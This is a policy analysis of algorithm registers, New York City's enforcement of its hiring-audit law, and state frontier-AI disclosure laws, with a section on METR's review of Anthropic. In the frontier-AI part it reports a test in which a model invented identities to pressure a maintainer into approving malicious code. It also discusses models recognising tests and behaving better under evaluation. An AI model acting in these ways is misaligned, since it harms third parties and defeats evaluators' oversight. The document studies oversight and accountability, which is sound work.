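Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation, but it still describes the pilot in the present tense and states that the city will decide afterwards whether the method is better for residents. It also claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

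The city doesn't report the pilot's results there, mention the Participatieraad or explain why it stopped. A reader could conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a fairer and more accurate system for no reason.

This is one of the city's better entries. It names three impact assessments and links to the one on data protection. The city's list of algorithms names no impact assessments for its retired model for detecting illegal subletting. Outsiders may also have influenced the decision to retire that model, but readers can't tell from the list.

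Smart Check may not be typical, since it is unusually well documented. Amsterdam released the code and documents immediately, apparently because it was proud of them, whereas the journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. The national benefits agency is a less encouraging example. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may need help avoiding large repayments. The Court of Audit identified serious flaws in the algorithm in May 2025 without needing a register entry, but its criticism did not stop the agency from using it.

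The Amsterdam case shows that outsiders can change an algorithm without a public register entry, but not that an earlier and fuller entry would have been useless. If the city had published the variables and planned tests in 2021, councillors could have debated the idea before the city spent most of the money. An honest account of how the project ended would also help other cities. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) uses the examples of risk profiling in Rotterdam and Amsterdam to argue for building up case-based judgements about algorithms. A city planning its own welfare model could learn much from Smart Check, but it would have to look outside the register.

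## How New York City enforced its hiring-audit law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) barely enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. It relied on complaints, which hardly anyone made, and the 32 companies it reviewed had all already published an audit. The commissioner who took over in January 2026 has a larger budget and brings much bigger cases, but does not seem to have announced one under the hiring law by December.

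Most of the evidence comes from State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's December 2025 audit of DCWP, which covers July 2023 to June 2025. Summaries by DLA Piper and DCI Consulting agree on the main findings. Both firms gain if employers expect a crackdown, because DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law and DCI conducts bias audits under it, including the HireVue audits with unexplained duplicates. Their summaries of the findings are therefore more reliable than their forecasts.

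### What the state's auditors found

The auditors tested the complaints system by making calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's line for information and complaints. Three quarters of these calls never reached DCWP. Many reached other agencies instead, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

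The state auditors then rechecked some of DCWP's work. The agency had reviewed 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had named in their publications, and it had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 possible problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the posting of results.

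The auditors described the 17 problems only as potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But differences of opinion are unlikely to explain the gap between one and 17. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had technical staff who could help. That office had already advised DCWP on writing the rules.

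The choice of companies matters more than the quality of the reviews. All 32 had published audit results, so even a perfect review could not have caught an employer that used a tool and published nothing. Choosing companies this way also gave employers an incentive not to publish, since only those that posted an audit were open to checking.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because the agency had mostly waited for complaints and had not asked why there were so few. The auditors looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sources DCWP did not routinely check.

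The agency had a better argument about its limited resources. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources to make up for this. She called the subject "outside the scope of the agency" and promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). DCWP's few hundred staff also have to enforce wage, scheduling and consumer laws, and recovering a courier's unpaid wages has a more certain result than reviewing impact ratios.

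DCWP accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, training across its divisions and more help from the technology office. It also promised to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its investigations. These changes should improve how DCWP handles a case after it begins.

DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to research why there were so few complaints. It also did not agree to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at selected ones.

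DCWP accepted a recommendation to monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. Gerchick and colleagues had found a new report for only 13 of the 25 organisations that posted one in 2023, so the agency could start by asking the other 12 whether they still use the audited tools. Monitoring renewals would not reach employers that have never published an audit.

### Why applicants seldom complain

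DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period the auditors examined, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an article written with AI assistance. Consistent with this, Mayuga's testimony describes the number of complaints as not significant.

The faulty phone line explains only a little of the low number of complaints. If both recorded complaints came by phone and three quarters of real callers failed to get through, the same share as in the test calls, about eight people would have tried to complain. Eight complaints in two years would still be very few for a city with millions of workers.

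A larger cause is that the law relies on applicants to report violations they can't see. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the law, invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit or notice. But without the notice, applicants lose their main reason to suspect that an employer used a tool at all.

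Suppose an employer unlawfully uses software to screen 1,000 applicants without telling them. One in 20 guesses that software was involved, one in 20 of those has heard of Local Law 144, and one in ten of those complains. The expected number of complaints is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.25. On average, the employer would have to screen 4,000 people to produce one complaint, and 16,000 for one to reach DCWP by phone. These proportions are invented, but the true ones would have to be far higher for complaints to work as a detection system.

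DCWP will probably hear more about employers that made some effort to comply than about those that ignored the law. An applicant who gets a notice but can't find the audit has something definite to report, while one who gets neither has only a rejection email. DCWP therefore can't resolve null compliance by waiting for complaints.

Local Law 144 lets job applicants ask an employer in writing what data a hiring tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, if the employer's website does not explain this. The employer has 30 days to answer. An applicant who suspects that an employer uses such a tool could ask, but an employer that thinks its software falls outside the law can reply that it has no such tool, and the applicant can't check.

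The state's auditors thought DCWP had done very little outreach, although Mayuga described roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and messages to community organisations when the rules came in. More publicity would help a little, but even an applicant who knows the law can't tell from a rejection whether a person or a program made the decision.

### Whether DCWP could search without a complaint

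*Null Compliance* reported in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The auditors were right that DCWP has this power, but it comes from a text other than the hiring-audit law.

Local Law 144 sets the penalties, sends cases to the city's administrative tribunals, and lets the city's lawyers ask a court to order an employer to comply. It does not specify how DCWP should open a case, and it neither grants the agency a power to investigate nor limits it to acting on complaints.

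New York City's charter, which defines the agency's general powers, fills the gap by authorising the commissioner to hold hearings, serve subpoenas and conduct investigations "in response to complaints or upon his or her own initiative". The charter lists the functions these powers serve, including enforcing municipal labour laws. A city law about how employers screen job applicants fits that description comfortably, though an employer might object that the list does not mention hiring software.

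DCWP also acted as if it had the power. It chose the 32 companies from publications, not from complaints. When it defended its usual approach to the auditors, it cited its resources and did not claim that the law forbade such searches.

DCWP could therefore have demanded that employers disclose which programs they use and how much the scores count, information researchers could not get, and subpoenaed any employer that refused. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview would then have had to show this instead of deciding it privately.

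DCWP could search for violations without examining every employer. If it examined 100 a year, chosen at random from those that use hiring software, it would learn roughly how common violations are, and the other employers would know that they might be examined later. DCWP currently has no estimate of the violation rate, so it can't show that its complaint-driven approach is adequate, and its critics can't show how many violations it misses.

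The power to go to court may be more useful than the power to fine. Using an unaudited tool is unlawful, so a court could order an employer to stop using it until it has a proper audit. That would be fairly strong oversight, because an outside authority would have stopped the system. But the employer could then resume using the tool after publishing an audit, even one with very poor impact ratios.

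### What silence costs an employer

Under New York City's penalty schedule, DCWP charges $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe $375 + $1,350 + (363 × $1,500), or $546,225. The usual estimate of the maximum, $547,500, is slightly higher because it applies the $1,500 fine from the first day.

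The total depends heavily on how many days of use the agency can prove:

| Days of use without an audit | Fine |
|---|---|
| 1 | $375 |
| 10 | $13,725 |
| 100 | $148,725 |
| 365 | $546,225 |

The total could exceed even the last figure, because missing notices count separately and, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out, the law does not cap the total. If a tribunal counted each applicant separately, an employer that screened 1,000 New Yorkers over a year without notice could owe about $1.5 million more. The fine would then grow with the number of people affected, as it should.

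Fines of this size could compete with the cost of a discrimination suit if employers expected to pay them. Suppose again that publishing a poor impact ratio raises the chance of losing a discrimination case by two percentage points. Silence is then cheaper unless the chance of a full-year fine for the missing audit is above a certain level:

| Cost of losing the case | Expected cost of publishing | Chance of a fine at which silence stops paying |
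|---|---|---|
| $365,000 | $7,300 | 1.3% |
| $1 million | $20,000 | 3.7% |
| $10 million | $200,000 | 37% |

The first row uses the amount of iTutorGroup's settlement with the EEOC. The two-point increase is a guess, and the calculations leave out the cost of the audit, so the real thresholds would be somewhat higher. In an ordinary case like the second row, though, fining about one violator in 27 would be enough.

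The fine would also have to cover a long period. If DCWP could prove only ten days of use, the employer in the second row would save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught, because the $13,725 fine would be less than the $20,000 it avoided. To deter such an employer, DCWP would need not only to identify it but also to obtain records proving longer use.

DCWP's enforcement fell far short of those levels. DCI reports that the auditors found enforcement actions rare and lacking in detail, and that the agency did not check whether employers had fixed the problems. Raising the maximum fine would have changed little, since even a doubled fine is a weak deterrent when hardly anyone expects to pay it. This supports the reformers' complaint that New York never properly tested its law, but they should ask for inspections before bigger fines.

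For a very large company facing a class action (the third row), the city would have to fine more than a third of violators for a full year before publication became the cheaper choice. Such a company's safest course is to drop a tool with poor ratios. Enforcement could encourage that too, if it made the company measure the ratios.

### DCWP under Sam Levine

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, became DCWP commissioner when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the agency as now behaving more like a state attorney general's office. In January, DCWP sued the delivery company Motoclick and its chief executive, seeking to close the business over alleged wage theft. The same month, it announced settlements of more than $5 million with food delivery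 platforms, one of which agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers.

The agency has also grown. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the Council that DCWP's budget for the 2027 fiscal year was about $78.5 million and that it had 409 employees and 561 authorised positions, the most in its history. The mayor's plan adds 181 positions by 2029. DCWP also has a new research and analytics division, which helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

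This makes a lack of resources a weaker excuse than before. A division that can analyse a delivery platform's pay records could probably check a table of selection rates, and it could easily spot an audit in which every group advanced at exactly the same rate. But not all the new positions are available for such work, since Levine told the Council that the first 77 would go towards implementing major new laws.

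In that May testimony, Levine named more than a dozen companies that the agency had pursued, including app companies, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer. None of the cases was about Local Law 144, and Levine did not mention hiring software. Three cases were against employment agencies, which the hiring law also covers, but Gibson Dunn explains that these agencies had charged job seekers illegal placement fees. Job seekers know when they have paid a fee and can produce a receipt, while an applicant whom software ranked 400th has no comparable knowledge or proof.

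AI became more prominent in Levine's work in the autumn. On 1 October, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) and the city's human rights and taxi commissions issued a joint statement on algorithmic tools and New Yorkers' rights, according to DCWP's *Advocacy*. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy stresses enforcing existing laws and making it easier for the city to challenge technology companies. Local Law 144 is an obvious example of one such law.

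So far DCWP has put more visible effort into other uses of AI. Levine (2026), in *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, concentrates on personalised prices and wages. In October the agency also proposed a rule on customer-service chatbots. Sundaram (2026) explains in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that businesses would have to disclose that they use such systems, let customers talk to a person and provide help in a reasonable time. The rule would give customers a stronger right to deal with a person than Local Law 144 gives job applicants, who can ask for an alternative to the software but whose request the employer can refuse.

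The Council has not amended the hiring law either. Julie Menin, now its speaker, introduced a bill in 2024 to create a working group that would review enforcement and offer guidance on passing criteria for hiring tools. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024) shows that the bill lapsed at the end of the session. The study under New York City Council's Local Law 25 of 2026 covers only the city's own employees, so it will reveal little about private employers.

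In May 2026 council member Julie Won proposed an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. According to Hoodline, the office would run a complaints website, publish consumer advice and recommend enforcement, but it could not impose penalties. It would probably receive complaints that 311 now loses. It would still depend largely on people knowing that an algorithm had affected them, unless DCWP also told it to investigate without waiting for complaints.

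In October, the Council considered a wider set of AI bills. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that they could impose heavy costs without matching benefits. Its objections included the bills' combination of private lawsuits, rewards for whistleblowers and possible criminal penalties (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). Rewards for whistleblowers would suit the hiring law well, because a recruiter knows whether anyone reads the applications that the software ranks last but currently has no particular reason to tell DCWP.

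The Comptroller's audit may have had some effect on employers through their lawyers. Cunningham and Witt (2026) list it among three developments employers should know about, and DLA Piper advises clients not to assume that their existing audits comply. Some employers may commission better audits, but others may choose the cheaper option of lowering the official weight of a score until the law no longer applies.

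### Lawsuits as another route

Unlike Local Law 144, a discrimination suit can challenge a hiring tool's results, not just missing paperwork. It can also force a company to hand over records and end with an order to change the system. The law leaves any right to bring such a suit intact.

The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024) warned that automated systems may contribute to unlawful discrimination. Since then, both the department and the EEOC have turned against the disparate-impact guidelines, so an applicant whose only evidence is a poor impact ratio can expect little federal help.

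The federal government still brings cases about automated hiring when the exclusion is explicit. Legal Reader describes a settlement with a company whose job advertisements, made with automated tools, said that only holders of certain work visas would be considered. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division did not accept the automation as an excuse. Anyone could see this exclusion by reading the advertisements, but disparate impact is seldom visible that way.

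States can fill some of the gap. Cunningham and Witt report that changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions. Illinois thus puts both rules in one law, whereas New York City relies on its separate human rights law to prohibit discrimination.

Private plaintiffs can also sue without waiting for an agency to act. The best-known example is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in 2023 against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time. By his account, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.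 The timing gave him a reason to suspect that software had rejected him, but most rejected applicants have no such clue.

In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. Local Law 144, by contrast, puts duties on employers but not on vendors. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The New York audits would not have helped with that claim, because they don't cover age.

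The case has brought out facts that no bias audit contained. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period at issue. In July 2025 Lin told the company to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features made by its subsidiary HiredScore. Neither fact shows that the tools discriminate, and the court did not decide that question in its 2024 and 2025 rulings, which concerned who could be sued and who could join the case.

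Lawsuits are a slow and uneven form of oversight. Mobley needed a lawyer, years of patience and an unusually long run of rejections, and companies can often settle before trial or keep the documents they hand over confidential. An applicant turned down for three jobs would have trouble bringing a case. Published audits could help such people, but mainly if the employers with poor ratios published them.

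Since 2023, DCWP has lacked a record of which employers have enabled which tools. The list of Workday's customers is close to such a record. The agency could use its charter powers to ask employers in the city for the same information, without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue.

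## What these results imply for disclosure laws on frontier AI models

Three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now rely on disclosure to supervise the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their laws avoid some of the faults of Local Law 144, because outsiders can tell fairly easily which companies the laws cover, and specialists read what those companies publish. But each developer still chooses most of what it measures and shows. In the best-documented case so far, outside evaluators could correct a company's account only because the company let them see its internal data.

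### What the three states require

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

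A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it addresses that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

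When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

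SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against the employees it covers for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

Governor Gavin Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York copied much of it. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The main differences are these:

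| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
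| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No section on it |

The New York office can also make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

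SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and no public count of incident reports or penalties seems to exist. A published framework is weak evidence that the law works, because the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The newer duties are hard to check from outside, since California exempts incident reports and summaries about internal use from its public records law. If the public hears of no incidents, there may have been none, developers may have reported them confidentially, or developers may have broken the law by not reporting them. Similarly, a job applicant in New York who can't find a bias audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

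### Which local faults carry over

Under Local Law 144, employers decide whether the law covers them, using weights that nobody else can see. Developers can't easily do this under SB 53, because revenue is much harder to hide. From January, New York State will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement naming their main owners and three contacts. This will give the state a list of covered companies, which DCWP has never had for employers.

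The revenue test can exempt the developer of a highly capable model from some disclosure requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state replaced a definition based on computing power with this test, narrowing the group of large developers. A start-up that raised $5 billion and trained a model as capable as any rival's, but had sold almost nothing, would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released, such as its languages and intended uses. It would not have to provide a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

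Developers also keep considerable discretion once the law covers them. Releasing a "substantially modified" model triggers a new report, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model, tampering with one, or loss of control over one, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

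In a recent test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to a report linked in the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, and the model was deceiving an outsider, not its developer, so the incident does not seem to fit any of the four categories. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, but a less open company could probably have kept quiet without breaking either state's reporting rule.

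The lack of a central archive matters less for frontier AI disclosures. Researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for 116 bias audits, but there are so few large frontier developers that one person could check all their websites in a day. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state's publication rules require developers to keep the old version online, so researchers should save copies.

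The incident reports will be in one place, but the public can't read them. From 2028 the New York office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals. Legislators who saw a total of two incidents would not know whether one company was responsible for both.

Like Local Law 144, the California and New York laws set no minimum level of safety. Unlike the hiring law, they make a developer's own promises binding. In New York, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its framework. How much this achieves depends on how specific the framework is. A company can clearly break a promise to stop training a model if it fails a named test, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures", so its lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording. New York has a slightly better basis for rejecting vague frameworks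 because it asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it.

Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. The company wrote both the old threshold and the new one, which may well be better, and it is also the first to judge whether it has crossed them.

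The greatest improvement over algorithm registers is in who reads the disclosures. Almost nobody in Amsterdam had heard of the city's register, and the professionals who read registers found them of little use. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a long technical assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, AP (2026) covered it the same day, and two specialists had published detailed analyses by 9 November. These readers understand the material, but they have little legal power. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public.

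Employees are better placed to report omissions, at least in California. An engineer who knows that a published risk summary left out a bad result is legally protected when reporting the omission to the attorney general, and can recover lawyers' fees after winning a retaliation lawsuit. Local Law 144 gives recruiters no comparable protections.

Enforcement could easily resemble New York City's, where DCWP waited for complaints that hardly anyone made. The incident rules in both states depend on developers to report their own incidents. New York State has at least addressed one of DCWP's excuses by having large developers share the cost of the new office. Its staff will have few companies to watch and can compare each company's framework with its actions.

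The fines under California's SB 53 are small relative to large developers' revenue. The maximum is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the $10 billion company. A New York employer that used one unaudited hiring tool every day for a year could owe more than half of SB 53's maximum. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine, but only if someone discovers the violation.

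### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Local Law 144's auditors could use only the data their clients and vendors chose to release. METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn with much better access, though much of what it learns is still never made public.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the development of better AI significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which Anthropic let METR read. There, the company's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

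The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

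METR's main assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

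Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

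The remaining evidence is a benchmark index, which supports a much weaker conclusion. METR's main analysis found scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Someone with only these numbers could argue for anything from little acceleration to an almost tripled pace. METR's judgement that the true figure is near 2 rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

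Still, METR's assessment disclosed its redactions more openly than most bias audits do. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Pooled bias audits usually don't warn readers that information is missing.

Publication allowed a specialist to check Anthropic against its own policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI, so that half of the argument relies on trust in colleagues.

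A few days before METR published its report, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the report, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR may have hastened this admission, but the company was already moving towards it, and companies have strong legal reasons to be careful in securities filings. The sequence is better than anything on record for New York's bias audits, though the change was in what the company disclosed, not in how it builds models.

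### Access by invitation

METR got access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and the terms varied from one review to the next. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. In the November assessment, METR saw far more and Anthropic redacted a great deal. A company that shows evaluators more also has more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

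Anthropic could also limit what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check might have found nothing remarkable, but a bank can't cancel part of its regulator's inspection in this way.

METR took no payment for the assessment, which avoids one of the main problems with New York's auditors, whose clients pay them. But it still depends on AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR and given it access to their models and free use of them. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.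 METR disclosed all of this, whereas New York doesn't require auditors of hiring software who aren't employed by the client to disclose whether they want a job there.

Despite this dependence, METR has criticised Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A reader who had only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have found the miscount.

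### Which access supports which conclusion

The kind of access auditors have matters as well as the amount, because different questions require different evidence. Using Local Law 144 as a case study, Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them send a system inputs they choose and observe the outputs without seeing its inner workings.

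With black-box access to a hiring tool, an auditor could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the scores differ, the tool caused the difference. The records that New York's auditors usually receive can't show this as clearly, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. The auditor also wouldn't have to rely on past results, which the client could select to look favorable. Cen and Alur point out that such tests don't expose trade secrets, keep working when the developer changes the system's internals, and can be run before anyone uses the system.

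Cen and Alur point out that sending a model questions can't reveal what its developers intended or whether they follow good practice. Auditors may also need partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Cen and Alur think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't tailor their methods to every system.

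METR's assessment was almost the reverse of a black-box audit. Its staff worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. That suited their question, because querying a model can't show how quickly its developer is making the next one. But they had to rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores. An evaluator who wanted to know whether an unreleased model would help someone build a weapon would need access to the model.

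Frontier models are also harder to audit because, unlike a CV scorer, they may behave better when they detect a test. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Such a model can pass a black-box audit and then act differently in ordinary use, even if the auditor is sure that the model produced the answers, which is the advantage Cen and Alur stress. Records of real use would help, but only the developer has them.

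Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, with the starting assumption playing the part of a legal presumption. This helps explain why METR and Anthropic could look at similar evidence and describe it differently. METR's interval for the benchmark index ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the law presumed that a developer's progress had less than doubled until someone proved otherwise, this evidence would not be enough to prove it. If the law presumed that progress had doubled until the developer disproved it, the same evidence would not clear the company either. (Anthropic's threshold uses a slightly different baseline, but the difficulty is the same.)

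SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave this choice to the developer, who writes the framework. An early warning threshold is supposed to trigger before anyone is certain, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the company. It may make sense to hold a regulator that can ban a model to a higher standard of proof than one that can only demand more tests.

### Disclosure first, or inspection now

The case for starting with disclosure is stronger for frontier models than it was for hiring tools. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. Trust is as odd a goal for this law as it was for the Dutch register. The legislature gave a better reason, which was that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and the government lacked timely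 and accurate information.

Published claims also give evaluators something to check. METR could find the faults in the February survey because Anthropic had put its argument in writing. Nobody knows yet how to measure most catastrophic risks, so a law that fixed a single test now might require a poor measure, as the median-score rule did for bias audits. If several companies publish different methods and outsiders can compare them, it could become clear which ones work.

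Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could deter a developer from inventing a result. The ban would be less useful against the kind of understatement METR found. The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, and both laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith. Readers also needed the range, but the acts require only summaries.

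Some of the most important information about frontier models is dangerous to publish, which is the harder problem for disclosure. An employer that posts a poor impact ratio mainly harms itself, but a developer that publishes details of how it doubled its pace may help every rival do the same, including careless ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. A company can easily argue that an embarrassing figure is also a trade secret, and the public can't tell whether it is.

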